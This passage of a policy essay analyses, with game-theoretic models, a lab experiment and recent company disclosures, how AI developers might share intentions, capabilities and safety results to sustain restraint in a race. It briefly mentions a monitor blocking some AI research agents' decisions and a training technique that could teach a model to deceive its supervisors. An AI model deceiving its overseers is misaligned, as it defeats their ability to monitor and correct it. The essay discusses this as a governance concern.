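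The payoff table in the December 2024 version of *The Manhattan Trap* uses the same numbers as the trust-dilemma table above but appears to reverse the off-diagonal entries. In it, a state that cooperates while its rival defects gets 2, and the rival gets 0. Cooperating would then be better whatever the rival did, and neither side would need to trust the other. The paper's text describes a trust dilemma, so this looks like a slip, but anyone reusing the table should check the current version.

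### What an inspection can do

Suppose A initially thinks there is only a 5% chance that B is holding back. A expects a payoff of 0.5 from holding back and 1.05 from racing, so it races. Then inspectors visit B's data centres. If B is holding back, it has a 90% chance of passing, because inspectors occasionally misread something innocent. If B is racing, it has a 30% chance of hiding its work and passing.

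If B passes, A should use Bayes' rule to update its belief that B is holding back. Among 1,000 rivals that look the same to A as B does, 50 would be holding back, and 45 of those would pass. The other 950 would be racing, and 285 of those would pass. So 45 of the 330 rivals that pass, or 13.6%, would be holding back. That probability is above the trust threshold, so A should now hold back.

| Disclosure by B | Chance of passing if restrained | Chance of passing if racing | A's belief after a pass |
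|---|---|---|---|
| Strict inspection | 90% | 30% | 13.6% |
| Weak inspection | 90% | 80% | 5.6% |
| A statement that either type would make | 100% | 100% | 5% |

The weak inspection hardly changes A, because most racing rivals would also pass it. A bare statement does not change A at all if a racing rival would be just as willing to make it.

The effect of a passed inspection depends on the ratio between the two pass rates. To lift A from 5% to the threshold, a restrained rival must be at least 2.375 times as likely to pass as a racing one. The strict inspection achieves a ratio of 3 and the weak one only 1.125. Even if restrained rivals always passed the weak inspection, its ratio would rise only to 1.25, so its designers should work on making it harder to cheat. They should also calculate the ratio using the pass rate of a racing rival that has prepared for the test, which is probably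 higher than the rate for one caught by surprise.

Repeated inspections can build trust quickly. Passing the strict inspection a second time would raise A's belief from 13.6% to 32%, if the two results are independent. Katzke and Futerman suggest that verification might mainly serve to establish initial trust, which would then grow as states saw each other comply with the treaty. But results are often not independent, because a rival that has hidden a data centre from inspectors once can probably do it again. A second inspection of the same kind may therefore add little. A different kind of check, such as protected whistleblower channels, would add more.

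Inspections can also end restraint by mistake. If A's belief had started at 15%, A would have held back without any inspection. But a restrained rival fails the strict inspection 10% of the time, and a failure would lower A's belief to about 2.5%, which is low enough to make A race.

The calculation so far covers only A's belief about B. B has to do the same calculation about A, and B learns nothing about A's activities from an inspection of B's own data centres. If B still expects A to race, B will race too, and A's new confidence will have been misplaced. Both sides therefore need to pass inspection, and each needs to know that its own result convinced the other.

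### A 10% risk against a 20% risk

The trust threshold is much higher in Katzke and Futerman's example, where the United States accepts a 10% risk from building superintelligence because it sees a 20% chance that China will otherwise build it. Under these simplifications, the United States would choose not to build it if it put the chance of China building it below 10%. Its confidence that China will hold back must therefore rise from 80% to more than 90%.

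The threshold is high because building looks fairly safe. If China holds back, the United States avoids only a 10% risk by holding back too, but if China builds, the United States gives up a 90% chance of a safe outcome by holding back.

The strict inspection would still be enough. Out of 1,000 rivals like China, 800 would be holding back and 200 would be building superintelligence. The inspection would pass 720 of the first group and 60 of the second. The chance that a rival that passed was building superintelligence would be 60 in 780, or 7.7%, so the United States should hold back. After the weak inspection, that chance would be about 18%, and the United States should still build.

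Evidence about the technology can have the same effect as evidence about China. The example counts only the risk of losing control. If adding the risks of war and political upheaval brought the total risk of building to 25%, the government should hold back even without an inspection. But if its engineers convinced it that the risk of losing control was only 2%, it would need to be more than 98% sure of China's restraint, which would take three independent passes on the strict inspection. A government that trusts its own safety methods can therefore need stronger verification before it accepts an agreement.

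Roussel and colleagues also argue that states act on the harm they expect from a catastrophe rather than on its true size. In their model, evidence of a rival's restraint can change a state's decision only when the expected harm falls in the range that makes the race a trust dilemma. They think the room for a moratorium currently appears limited.

### Waiting to see whether the rival stops

In the tables, both sides choose at the same time, but a company can also wait and see. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he would probably advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei said he would prefer this too, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Their answers are more informative than general support for a slowdown because the question stipulated that rivals would stop. However, a company that planned to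 cheat could have given the same answers.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote this exchange and ask why companies with such preferences might fail to stop. In their model, two firms advance a dangerous technology until they choose to stop, and a firm that stops can't restart. Each firm is either a rational type, which would rather stop if the other does, or a type that never stops. When one firm stops, the other finds out after a random delay.

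The firms can try to coordinate in two ways. One can stop first and hope the other will follow once it hears the news, which works better when news travels fast. Or both can stop on an agreed date, but then fast news can do harm. A firm that doubts its rival can keep going past the date and stop only once it has confirmed that the rival has stopped. If news is slow, waiting for confirmation is dangerous, because the firm's continued progress prolongs the risk of disaster for both. If news is fast, waiting adds little risk, so each firm prefers to wait and neither stops.

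In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, rational firms can stop together on an agreed date, but they might also race forever. If the average delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3 units, neither firm ever stops in any equilibrium. A firm benefits from stopping first only if the delay is shorter than 0.56 units. Even with instant news, their formula only puts an upper limit of about 30% on the chance that two rational firms race forever.

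With the same numbers, better monitoring does harm only when the chance that the rival is rational is between about 7% and 12%. This result also depends on the assumption that stopping is permanent. An AI company that paused and found its competitor still training could resume the next day, so it would risk much less by pausing first. Still, the model gives some reason for rivals to agree on a date for a trial pause and to avoid a monitoring system that encourages each of them to wait for the other.

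### Deterring a side that would cheat

Information about preferences doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, but the prospect of B noticing and responding in time might deter A from defecting.

Suppose both have agreed to hold back, and each will start racing if it catches the other cheating. If A cheats, B catches it with probability q and responds before A benefits, so both end up racing and A gets 1. Otherwise A gets 12. A's expected payoff from cheating is 12(1 − q) + q, or 12 − 11q. This is less than the 10 that A gets by complying if q is greater than 2/11, or about 18%, so monitoring that caught only one violation in five would be enough to deter cheating.

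The result depends on several assumptions:

- B's response has to be credible. It is in this table, because B gets 1 by racing against a racing rival and 0 by holding back. In Chicken, B would do better to give way, so A might not believe the threat.
- A has to know roughly how good B's monitoring is. A secret method of detection might catch A, but it won't deter it.
- There are no false alarms. If an honest side faced a 10% chance of a false accusation that started a race, it would expect only 9.1 from complying, and q would have to exceed about 26%.
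- B responds before A gains anything. If A could keep a payoff of 6 even after B caught it, q would have to exceed 1/3. If A could keep 10 or more, even perfect detection would not be enough.

The required q also rises with the value of racing alone. If that value were 100 instead of 12, q would have to exceed 91%. A state that expects superintelligence to bring lasting dominance is therefore much harder to deter than a company that expects a single year of high sales.

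Detection also has to come early enough, and the time available can shrink while both sides comply. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower that starts six months behind. Neither trains more capable systems during the pause, but both keep acquiring chips, doubling their computing power every six months. A follower that cheated at the start would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. If it first complied for two years, it would need only 5.74 months because it would have much more computing power.

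As the time to respond gets shorter, the countries must spend more on monitoring to deter a secret advance. Gan finds that they can sustain the pause as long as monitoring costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. In the main example, the pause can last 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend that to 31.8 months, while at double the cost the countries could not sustain a pause at all. If both also carried out matching safety research that the other could verify, the limit would be 25.5 months.

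These dates come from an illustrative scenario with assumed payoffs, so they are not forecasts. They also leave out the security risk of letting a rival's inspectors in, which could make the limit arrive sooner. But the mechanism seems plausible, and it suggests that inspectors who are fast enough in the first year of a pause may be too slow in the third. Growth in computing power causes the problem, so a cap on new chips would probably ease it.

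### Keeping pace with safety

Restraint can also mean slowing down without stopping. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models two firms that can each choose any speed of development from zero (a pause) to one (the fastest possible). Each firm's capability is its total progress so far, and the capability frontier is the capability of the leading firm.

The model also has a safety threshold, which represents the state of AI safety research or how well institutions have prepared. The threshold rises at a constant speed, g, which is slower than the firms' top speed, and neither firm can affect it. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, there is a hazard, the chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard may grow as the frontier gets further ahead of the threshold, and it continues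 during a pause until the threshold catches up.

Before any disaster, each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. The numbers α and β measure the strength of these effects, and α is larger. When the firms pace, both move along the safety threshold at speed g, which avoids the hazard but slows their profit growth.

Whether the firms pace depends on how the hazard compares with the profit growth they give up. If both race instead of pacing, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If only one speeds up, its profits grow faster by (1 − g)α, because its rival's capability isn't rising any faster. These two quantities are the model's cutoffs. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, and a hazard that is the same at any distance above the safety threshold, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

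| Hazard | Equilibria | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing, with no lasting pacing | Both firms earn more in an open race than by pacing together |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing | Both prefer to pace together, but each would race against a rival that always races |
| Above 1 | Pacing, with no permanent race | A firm slightly ahead gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does |

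These results apply to strategies that respond only to the current capabilities and safety threshold. When the hazard is below 0.5, the firms are in something like Deadlock, where neither wants an agreement.

The middle range is the most interesting for disclosure. Suppose the hazard is 0.9 and the firms discount future profits at a rate of 3 per unit of time. Measured against its current profits, each firm gets 0.400 if both pace and 0.345 if both race. A firm that raced forever against a rival that never noticed would get 0.417, and its rival would get 0.256. These payoffs have the ranking of a prisoner's dilemma. If the firms can see each other's progress immediately, they can still pace, because a firm that speeds up will set off a race and get 0.345 instead of 0.400.

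Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm's newest capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time before it deploys them. This delay gives a firm that secretly speeds up a head start. Its rival keeps pacing until it sees the new model, and never closes the gap even if it races from then on. With the same numbers, their formula gives the following payoffs from cheating.

| Lag before the rival finds out | Payoff from cheating |
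|---|---|
| None | 0.345 |
| 0.25 | 0.377 |
| 0.61 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.410 |
| It never finds out | 0.417 |

Since pacing is worth 0.400, the firms can sustain it only if the lag is no longer than about 0.61. The unit of time is arbitrary, so that limit doesn't correspond to any particular number of months. Because mutual racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, a short lag makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it.

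Faster safety research reduces the need for disclosure. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.6, the upper cutoff would fall from 1 to 0.8, below the hazard of 0.9, so the firms could sustain pacing however long the lag. But starting late makes pacing harder. If the firms were level but already above the safety threshold, they would pause to let safety catch up only if the wait were shorter than about 0.12 units of time. With a longer wait, they would give up too much growth and face the hazard for too long, so both would race.

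The model assumes that a hidden capability creates neither profit nor danger until the firm deploys it. This looks doubtful, because AI companies use their unreleased systems internally, where they could already do harm. The model may therefore understate the danger during the lag, although a firm that recognised this danger would also have less reason to cheat.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before deployment. They suggest an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor working inside the company, and give METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, as an example. To deter cheating in this model, the evaluator would have to see unreleased AI models and tell the rival promptly if the company was moving faster than agreed. If the evaluator reported only once a year, the rival could take up to a year to learn of cheating,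 and testing only released models would not shorten the rival's delay at all.

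## Choosing what to disclose: intentions, capabilities or safety results

A disclosure can raise a rival's trust above its threshold only if it addresses the belief that keeps the rival racing. If a company expects its competitor to exploit any pause, a good safety score from that competitor won't persuade it to slow down. If it fears instead that the competitor is about to finish a dangerous system, assurances of goodwill may not help much. The discloser therefore has to work out what the rival has got wrong before deciding what to publish.

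| | Intentions | Capabilities | Safety results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A dated promise not to start a training run | A model's score on a hard test | How often a model's safeguards fail |
| Belief it addresses | The discloser would race even if its rival stopped | The discloser is further ahead or behind than it really is | The discloser is neglecting safety, or the technology is safe enough to rush |
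| How easy it is to fake | Very easy, unless the promise is costly | Strength is hard to fake in a live demonstration but easy to hide | Fairly easy, by choosing the tests or the version tested |
| How soon it goes out of date | When leaders or circumstances change | Often within months | With the next version, though a newly found flaw may matter for longer |
| How much it helps a rival catch up | Little | Little for a score, a great deal for a method | Often some, because it reveals capability |

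A demonstration can prove that a company has a capability, but not that it has no greater ones. Capability disclosures are therefore better at correcting a rival's underestimate than its overestimate, although the overestimate is usually what frightens the rival. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives a Cold War example. In 1957, Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States built its own quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 while the Soviet Union had four. The true number would have alarmed the United States less, but the Soviet Union would have struggled to prove that it had no other missiles.

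Safety results often reveal capability too. To show that its safeguards stop a model from helping with cyberattacks, a developer has to give some idea of what the model could do without them. Even a failure rate can be revealing if the total is published with it. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that a monitor had blocked about one in 47,000 decisions by its research and engineering agents. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the same release gave a total of more than a billion decisions in August, with about 30,000 agents working at any one time. Publishing the total let outsiders work out that the monitor was blocking some 20,000 decisions a month, but it also showed competitors how heavily Anthropic relies on agents.

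Sharing a technique with a rival is in the discloser's own interest if the technique makes the rival's system safer without speeding up its development, and if an accident would hurt both sides.

### When knowing the rival's capability raises the risk

Accurate information about capability can make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows this with a model of n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest capability minus s wins, so taking fewer precautions improves a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI succeeds with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

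A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger µ is, the more capability matters and the less a team gains by skimping on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues derive the equilibrium under three information conditions. If the teams know nobody's capability, including their own, they all choose the same safety level, s. A team that lowers s by a small ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing, so its expected payoff rises by seε/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, so the cut also lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(en).

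If each team knows only its own capability, x, the more capable teams take more precautions because they expect to win anyway.

If every team knows everyone's capability, the leader considers only Δ, its lead over the second team. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to lower its own safety below s − Δ. Its payoff would be almost s − Δ at best, compared with s(1 − e) if it stayed behind. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, the highest safety level at which the second team has nothing to gain by overtaking.

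| What each team knows | Safety level (never above 1) | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en), or 0 if µ ≥ en |
| Its own capability | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] if µ < en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)µⁿ] |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e for the leader | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] if µ < e; otherwise add (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)µⁿ] to that |

Suppose two teams compete with e = 1 and µ = 2. If neither knows any capabilities, both take every precaution and the risk is 0. A team that lowered its safety to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 55%, but its chance of winning safely would fall to about 49%. The risk rises to 1/3 if each team knows only its own capability, and to 5/12, or about 42%, if both capabilities are public.

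Some particular pairs of capabilities show why publicity raises the average.

| Capabilities | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if both are public |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 0.4 | 25% | 0% |
| 1.5 and 1.4 | 25% | 90% |
| 0.3 and 0.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Average over all pairs | 33% | 42% |

A capable team that doesn't know its rival's strength chooses the same safety level whether the rival is close or far behind. Once it knows, it can be more careful if the rival is far behind, but it abandons nearly all its precautions if the rival is close. With these numbers, the margin is below 1 in three-quarters of races, and the leader skimps on safety in all of them.

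Armstrong and colleagues conclude that more information increases the danger, but their formulas contain an exception. With enmity e = 0.5 and µ = 1, the risk is about 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when both teams' capabilities are public. They note this exception and suggest encouraging teams to share more when enmity and µ are low.

The formulas also suggest that enmity deserves more attention than secrecy. In the example with µ = 2, hiding each team's capability from the other would cut the risk from 42% to 33%, while halving enmity and leaving the capabilities public would cut it to 23%. If part of the enmity comes from a false belief about what the rival would do after winning, credibly disclosing intentions might reduce the risk more than concealing test scores.

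### When luck matters

In that model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption for a race between two states. If their scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability exp(mk₁)/[exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)], where m is the decisiveness of the race. When m is 0, both states are equally likely to win, and as m grows, the outcome approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues' model.

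The effect is easiest to see when two equally capable states know they are equal, which is the most dangerous situation in the earlier model. With e = 1, Emery-Xu and colleagues' payoffs imply that each state chooses a safety level of 2/m, capped at 1.

| m | Chance of winning with no precautions against an equal rival that takes all of them | Safety level each state chooses | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|
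| 2 | 88% | 1 | 0% |
| 4 | 98% | 0.5 | 50% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.33 | 67% |
| 20 | Almost 100% | 0.1 | 90% |

Emery-Xu and colleagues then average over all possible capabilities, with e = 0.9 and µ = 1.44. They find that public information is safer than private information when m is below about 6, and more dangerous when m is higher. According to the summary of this finding in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), revealing capabilities reduces risk except when a race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners on safety nearly guarantees victory.

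Publicity may do little harm even when the exception applies. For the same values of e and µ, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, which assume luck plays no part, give a risk of about 49.5% in both conditions. The large difference in the two-team example above came from higher enmity and a wider range of capabilities.

So the two papers agree more than their main conclusions suggest. Luck accounts for most of the difference between them, because it makes skimping on safety less worthwhile. As m falls, leaders and laggards who know how close they are to each other quickly become more careful. States that know only their own capability adjust more slowly, because most of their danger comes from weak states that take risks and win.

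Decisiveness can also change during a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that in 1939 and 1940, when scientists were still publishing important results on fission, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the uncertainty had fallen enough that the United States could accurately forecast how long the remaining work would take. If an AI race develops in the same way, publishing capabilities may be safest early on and become riskier as the rivals learn exactly what further effort will achieve. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness (m) to be high when a technology is an iteration of an existing one, so frontier AI may already be fairly decisive.

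Both models leave out several things that matter when choosing what to disclose. For example, they treat capabilities as fixed, so no developer can catch up by learning from what a rival reveals. In Jensen and colleagues' model, when better performance makes a system much harder to make safe, a subsidy that narrows the gap between two developers' capabilities encourages both to cut corners on safety. Publishing a training method could have the same effect by helping the laggard catch up.

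The models also assume at first that only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues drop this assumption in an extension, the race becomes more dangerous. If the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's and e = 1, states that know nobody's capability choose half the safety level they otherwise would (unless that level was already at the maximum). The extension seems closer to AI, where a company that finishes second can still release a dangerous model.

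The laggard's behaviour also depends on how hostile the rivals are. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*'s model, when competitors are only moderately adversarial or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. Telling a weak, moderately hostile rival that it is far behind would then be fairly safe.

Emery-Xu and colleagues give historical examples of these effects. The launch of Sputnik made a close rivalry public in 1957, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to the delayed American satellite programme. South Africa's secret nuclear weapons programme, by contrast, didn't set off a race. These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it, since each country's choices could have many other explanations and the researchers picked the cases to fit.

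### A laboratory race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han analysed 338 online participants in 172 pairs, with each participant playing a company racing to develop a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also had a higher immediate payoff of 2.4 units against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe.

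The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the task. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. A winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds of the 60% treatment therefore had a 30% chance of losing everything.

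The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. Players did not choose Unsafe significantly less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and a separate measure of their attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. (The researchers added the 10% treatment later.)

The findings about race position come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after these predictions failed. In the fullest analysis, when the race was level and a player had just chosen Safe, the player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. After both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe next by about 34%. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would choose it about 57% of the time when one step behind.

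The effect of falling behind is less certain than the effect of the opponent's last move. It was barely significant in that analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in a version that left out the player's first move (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect was slightly reversed, with those further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

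The rules also gave players who were far behind a reason to choose Unsafe. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so someone with no chance of catching up could collect the higher payoff without any risk. An AI company in last place can still be harmed by its own accidents, though one close to bankruptcy might feel that it can't.

The experiment gives a reason for caution about publishing race positions. A company that learns it is one step behind may take more risks, and it may skip a safety test if it learns that a competitor has skipped one. The same tendency to copy could make publishing safety practices beneficial if most companies are in fact careful.

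But every player in every treatment could see the opponent's progress and last move, so the experiment did not compare disclosure with secrecy. The players also risked only their own earnings, while an AI disaster could harm everyone. Unlike AI developers, they had no boards or regulators, and they did not have years to reconsider. A more useful test would show some pairs only each other's progress, others only each other's safety choices, and others neither.

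### Two disclosures about pace

Public tests of AI models can't show how much AI is speeding up its own development, as Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself*, so outsiders need evidence from inside the companies. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, that evidence comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases. Anthropic and OpenAI each published a new measure of the pace of AI development in the autumn of 2026.

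Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published on 17 September, estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude performs. It uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Mint reported that 26% of the work had reached AL4 by August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

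A competitor can check very little of this. It can apply the same scale to its own work and see whether Anthropic's releases are speeding up, but it can't read the internal records, such as Slack messages, that Anthropic based the figures on. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledged that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries its own risks.

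The boundary between AL3 and AL4 is a particular weakness. It depends on how closely someone directed a task, and so much of the work falls near it that a slightly more generous rater could raise the figure considerably. A rival therefore has to trust that Anthropic applied the same standard in February and August.

Still, the index improves on some of Anthropic's earlier evidence. In a May 2026 review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR thought a survey of how staff used the models provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and framing. It also objected that the argument didn't account for the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. The index partly addresses both criticisms, because it draws on work records and covers partial automation. But it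 measures who does the work rather than how fast it gets done, so a reader can't infer that research has sped up by 26% or any other amount.

When Anthropic released the index, it repeated its plan to bring in embedded evaluators with access comparable to its employees' (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). An evaluator with that access could re-rate a random sample of the same tasks and publish how often the new ratings matched the original ones, without publishing the tasks.

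On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed the perplexity of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, a short piece of text or code, on data kept out of its training. A model that narrows the choice to ten equally likely tokens has a perplexity of 10, so lower is better. OpenAI reports the logarithm, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and to below 0.8 for recent models. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, a fall from 0.99 to 0.8 means that perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.2.

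Small differences on this scale seem to matter. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki wrote that a model at about 0.76 began producing important mathematical results. He expected further capabilities between 0.68 and 0.7 but did not know what they would be. He proposed that companies agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measures, and that no company cross one until it could monitor its models better. He did not specify a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

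A rival with the test data could check more of OpenAI's pretraining metrics than of Anthropic's index. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the data as a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code. Microsoft apparently had the data. Its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on the same dataset, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to a Japanese news item, HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開*. If OpenAI's numbers are right, Microsoft can see how its own model compares. But it can't run the test on OpenAI's unreleased models or confirm that the test code and near-copies of it stayed out of their training data.

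Even an honestly reported perplexity score can mislead. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki listed several weaknesses: developers use different data, nobody knows the lowest score a model could achieve, and perplexity doesn't reflect advances made after the initial training, such as teaching a model to reason step by step. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that the graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of the progress in those years. Mowshowitz also mentioned a concern that the graph might not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens.

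An agreed limit would also give companies a reason to look weaker than they are, whereas at present they might exaggerate their progress to impress investors or discourage competitors. Under a limit, a company might submit an unfinished version of its model or put its effort into the later training that perplexity doesn't measure.

The disclosure is some evidence of OpenAI's intentions because the company gave something up to make it. Pachocki admitted that it gives competitors a clearer view of where OpenAI stands, and companies usually keep such data as trade secrets. But the disclosure doesn't prove restraint, since a company that is ahead might also publish its lead to persuade others to drop out of the race.

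OpenAI's release also puts competitors closer to the public-information condition in the models. Mowshowitz reads the graph as showing a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap to an internal model. A competitor far behind might stop trying to win, while one just behind might cut its safety testing to catch up. But revealing unreleased progress also shortens the delay before competitors learn of it, and that delay is what makes secret acceleration advantageous in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The release would do more to discourage secret acceleration if OpenAI's competitors were publishing too and had already agreed on a pace.

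### Matching the disclosure to the belief

A discloser should withhold precise capability rankings when rivals are close and hostile and a small lead would probably decide the race. It should also withhold methods that would let a trailing rival catch up, even when publishing the score itself would be harmless. The case for publishing scores is stronger if the gap is wide or luck plays a large part in the outcome.

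This advice is awkward to follow because a company often has to know its rival's capability to tell whether the race is close. Also, if companies publish their scores whenever the gap is wide, a competitor will conclude from a missing score that the race is tight. Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can also interfere with building trust. Rivals would do better to agree beforehand what each will publish and what only an outside evaluator will see, and then keep to that however the race is going.

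| Mistaken belief | Disclosure that suits it | Capability detail |
|---|---|---|
| "They would race even if we stopped." | A specific, costly commitment, such as a dated halt to a named training run | Withhold it, except what others need to recognise a breach |
| "They are about to win," when they are not | An outside evaluator's finding that their best internal model is below an agreed level | Publish the finding; withhold the exact score if the race is close |
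| "They are far behind," when they are close | A commitment to a common pace first, then capability reports to an evaluator | Withhold the ranking until the commitment is in place |
| "They are neglecting safety." | Results on agreed tests of the version they actually use | Publish pass or fail; give the evaluator the full scores |
| "This technology is safe enough to rush." | A demonstration of a serious failure and of what prevented it | Publish enough to show the danger; withhold the methods that made the model more capable |
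| "Their AI is already improving itself without people." | A regular measure of automation that an evaluator has sampled and rated again | Publish the trend; withhold research methods and results |

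## Why developers resist disclosure and what could change their minds

A company may know exactly which disclosure would reassure its rivals and still refuse to make it. Some of its reasons also protect the public, while others protect only the company. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the company would share the information with an evaluator or government office that kept it confidential and had no AI product of its own. Such an arrangement would remove most worries about imitation and attackers, so a company that still refused would more likely be trying to avoid judgement.

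### Secrets, security and the law

Developers' most obvious worry is that a competitor may need only weeks to copy a training method that took them a year to develop. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, October 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators working inside their offices could take proprietary information to rivals. Reuters relied on two unnamed people familiar with the talks, who also said that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over the full text of reports.

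The fear is reasonable, because an evaluator who has spent months with one company's code can't forget it before starting work at another. One of those people said the measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. If the ban applied to individuals rather than organisations, an evaluating organisation could still compare companies by sending a separate team to each.

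These measures don't settle what an evaluator may publish. Someone with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk. For example, a training technique might be commercially valuable and also be the reason a model has learned to deceive its supervisors, so withholding it would protect the company's investment but also hide the danger.

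Security is a stronger reason for secrecy, since a detailed account of how safeguards fail can show attackers how to get past them. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, accept that hiding how a well-built system works can make it harder to attack. But they warn against relying on this, because an attacker may find a flaw before anyone publishes it. Security researchers usually prefer coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the developer privately and gives them time to fix the flaw before publishing it.

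This practice fits AI imperfectly. A developer can often repair ordinary software in days, but it may not know how to remove a dangerous ability from a model, so the delay might have no natural end. That is a good reason to withhold a working attack for a long time, but not to withhold the fact that the safeguards failed.

Antitrust law discourages companies from talking to each other, because competitors that agree to slow development may look like a cartel restricting output. In September 2026, Amodei asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist,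 Chris Lehane, also saw no need for a waiver for safety talks. OpenAI had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

How much antitrust law should worry companies depends on what they want to discuss. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 policy statement in which the two federal antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise concerns. The statement doesn't necessarily cover coordination over the pace of development, capabilities or release dates. Antitrust is therefore a weak excuse for hiding a newly discovered flaw, though a better one for not agreeing on a date to pause. Companies that want more certainty can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan.

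### The California suit and the fear of liability

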